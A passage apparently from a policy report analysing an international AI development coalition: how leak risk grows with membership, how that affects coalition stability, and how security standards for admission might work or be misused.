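If the coalition had a decisive lead, states might join less for the benefits than from fear of what members could do to them, which would raise the membership premium just as effectively. But states that couldn't join would have far more reason to steal the model or sabotage the project. And if nine members shared the model, none would have a lead over the others. Whichever member had the data centres on its territory could shut the rest out, so they would keep their premium only as long as it let them use the model.

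### Leaks from a larger membership

Every new member adds places where a model or method can leak. If each member independently has a 5 percent chance a year of causing a serious leak, the chance of at least one such leak in a year is 14 percent with three members and 37 percent with nine.

This makes a large coalition harder to hold together. Suppose that a serious leak gives outsiders the whole benefit for that year and that nothing leaks otherwise. A country that leaves a coalition of nine then has a 34 percent chance of benefiting from a leak by one of the other eight. Its premium for staying falls from 24 to 15.9, which is too little to keep it in, and the largest stable coalition shrinks from nine members to seven. If outsiders already obtain half of the benefit by other means, the largest stable coalition shrinks from seven to six. If they already obtain 90 percent (s = 0.9), it stays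 at four because little is left to leak.

The members' security matters more than their number. Eight members with a 1 percent risk each and one with a 30 percent risk have a combined risk of a leak of 35 percent, almost the same as nine members at 5 percent each. Without the weakest member, the combined risk would be 8 percent. A project could therefore set a minimum security level for admission, or give its less secure members only API access.

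Research consortia have used selective admission before. According to Atallah, members of the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an American venture with 21 firms, voted on whether to let a new firm buy shares. But selective admission doesn't stop every leak. The results of SEMATECH, a chipmaking consortium, also benefited firms outside it.

A vote on admission would also let members turn away states for reasons other than security. A leading member could cite security when it really wanted to keep a competitor out, and the applicant would have no easy way to tell. Published security standards and outside inspections would make this pretext harder to use. An applicant could also learn from them how much it had to spend before joining, and compare that with what it would lose by waiting for a copy.
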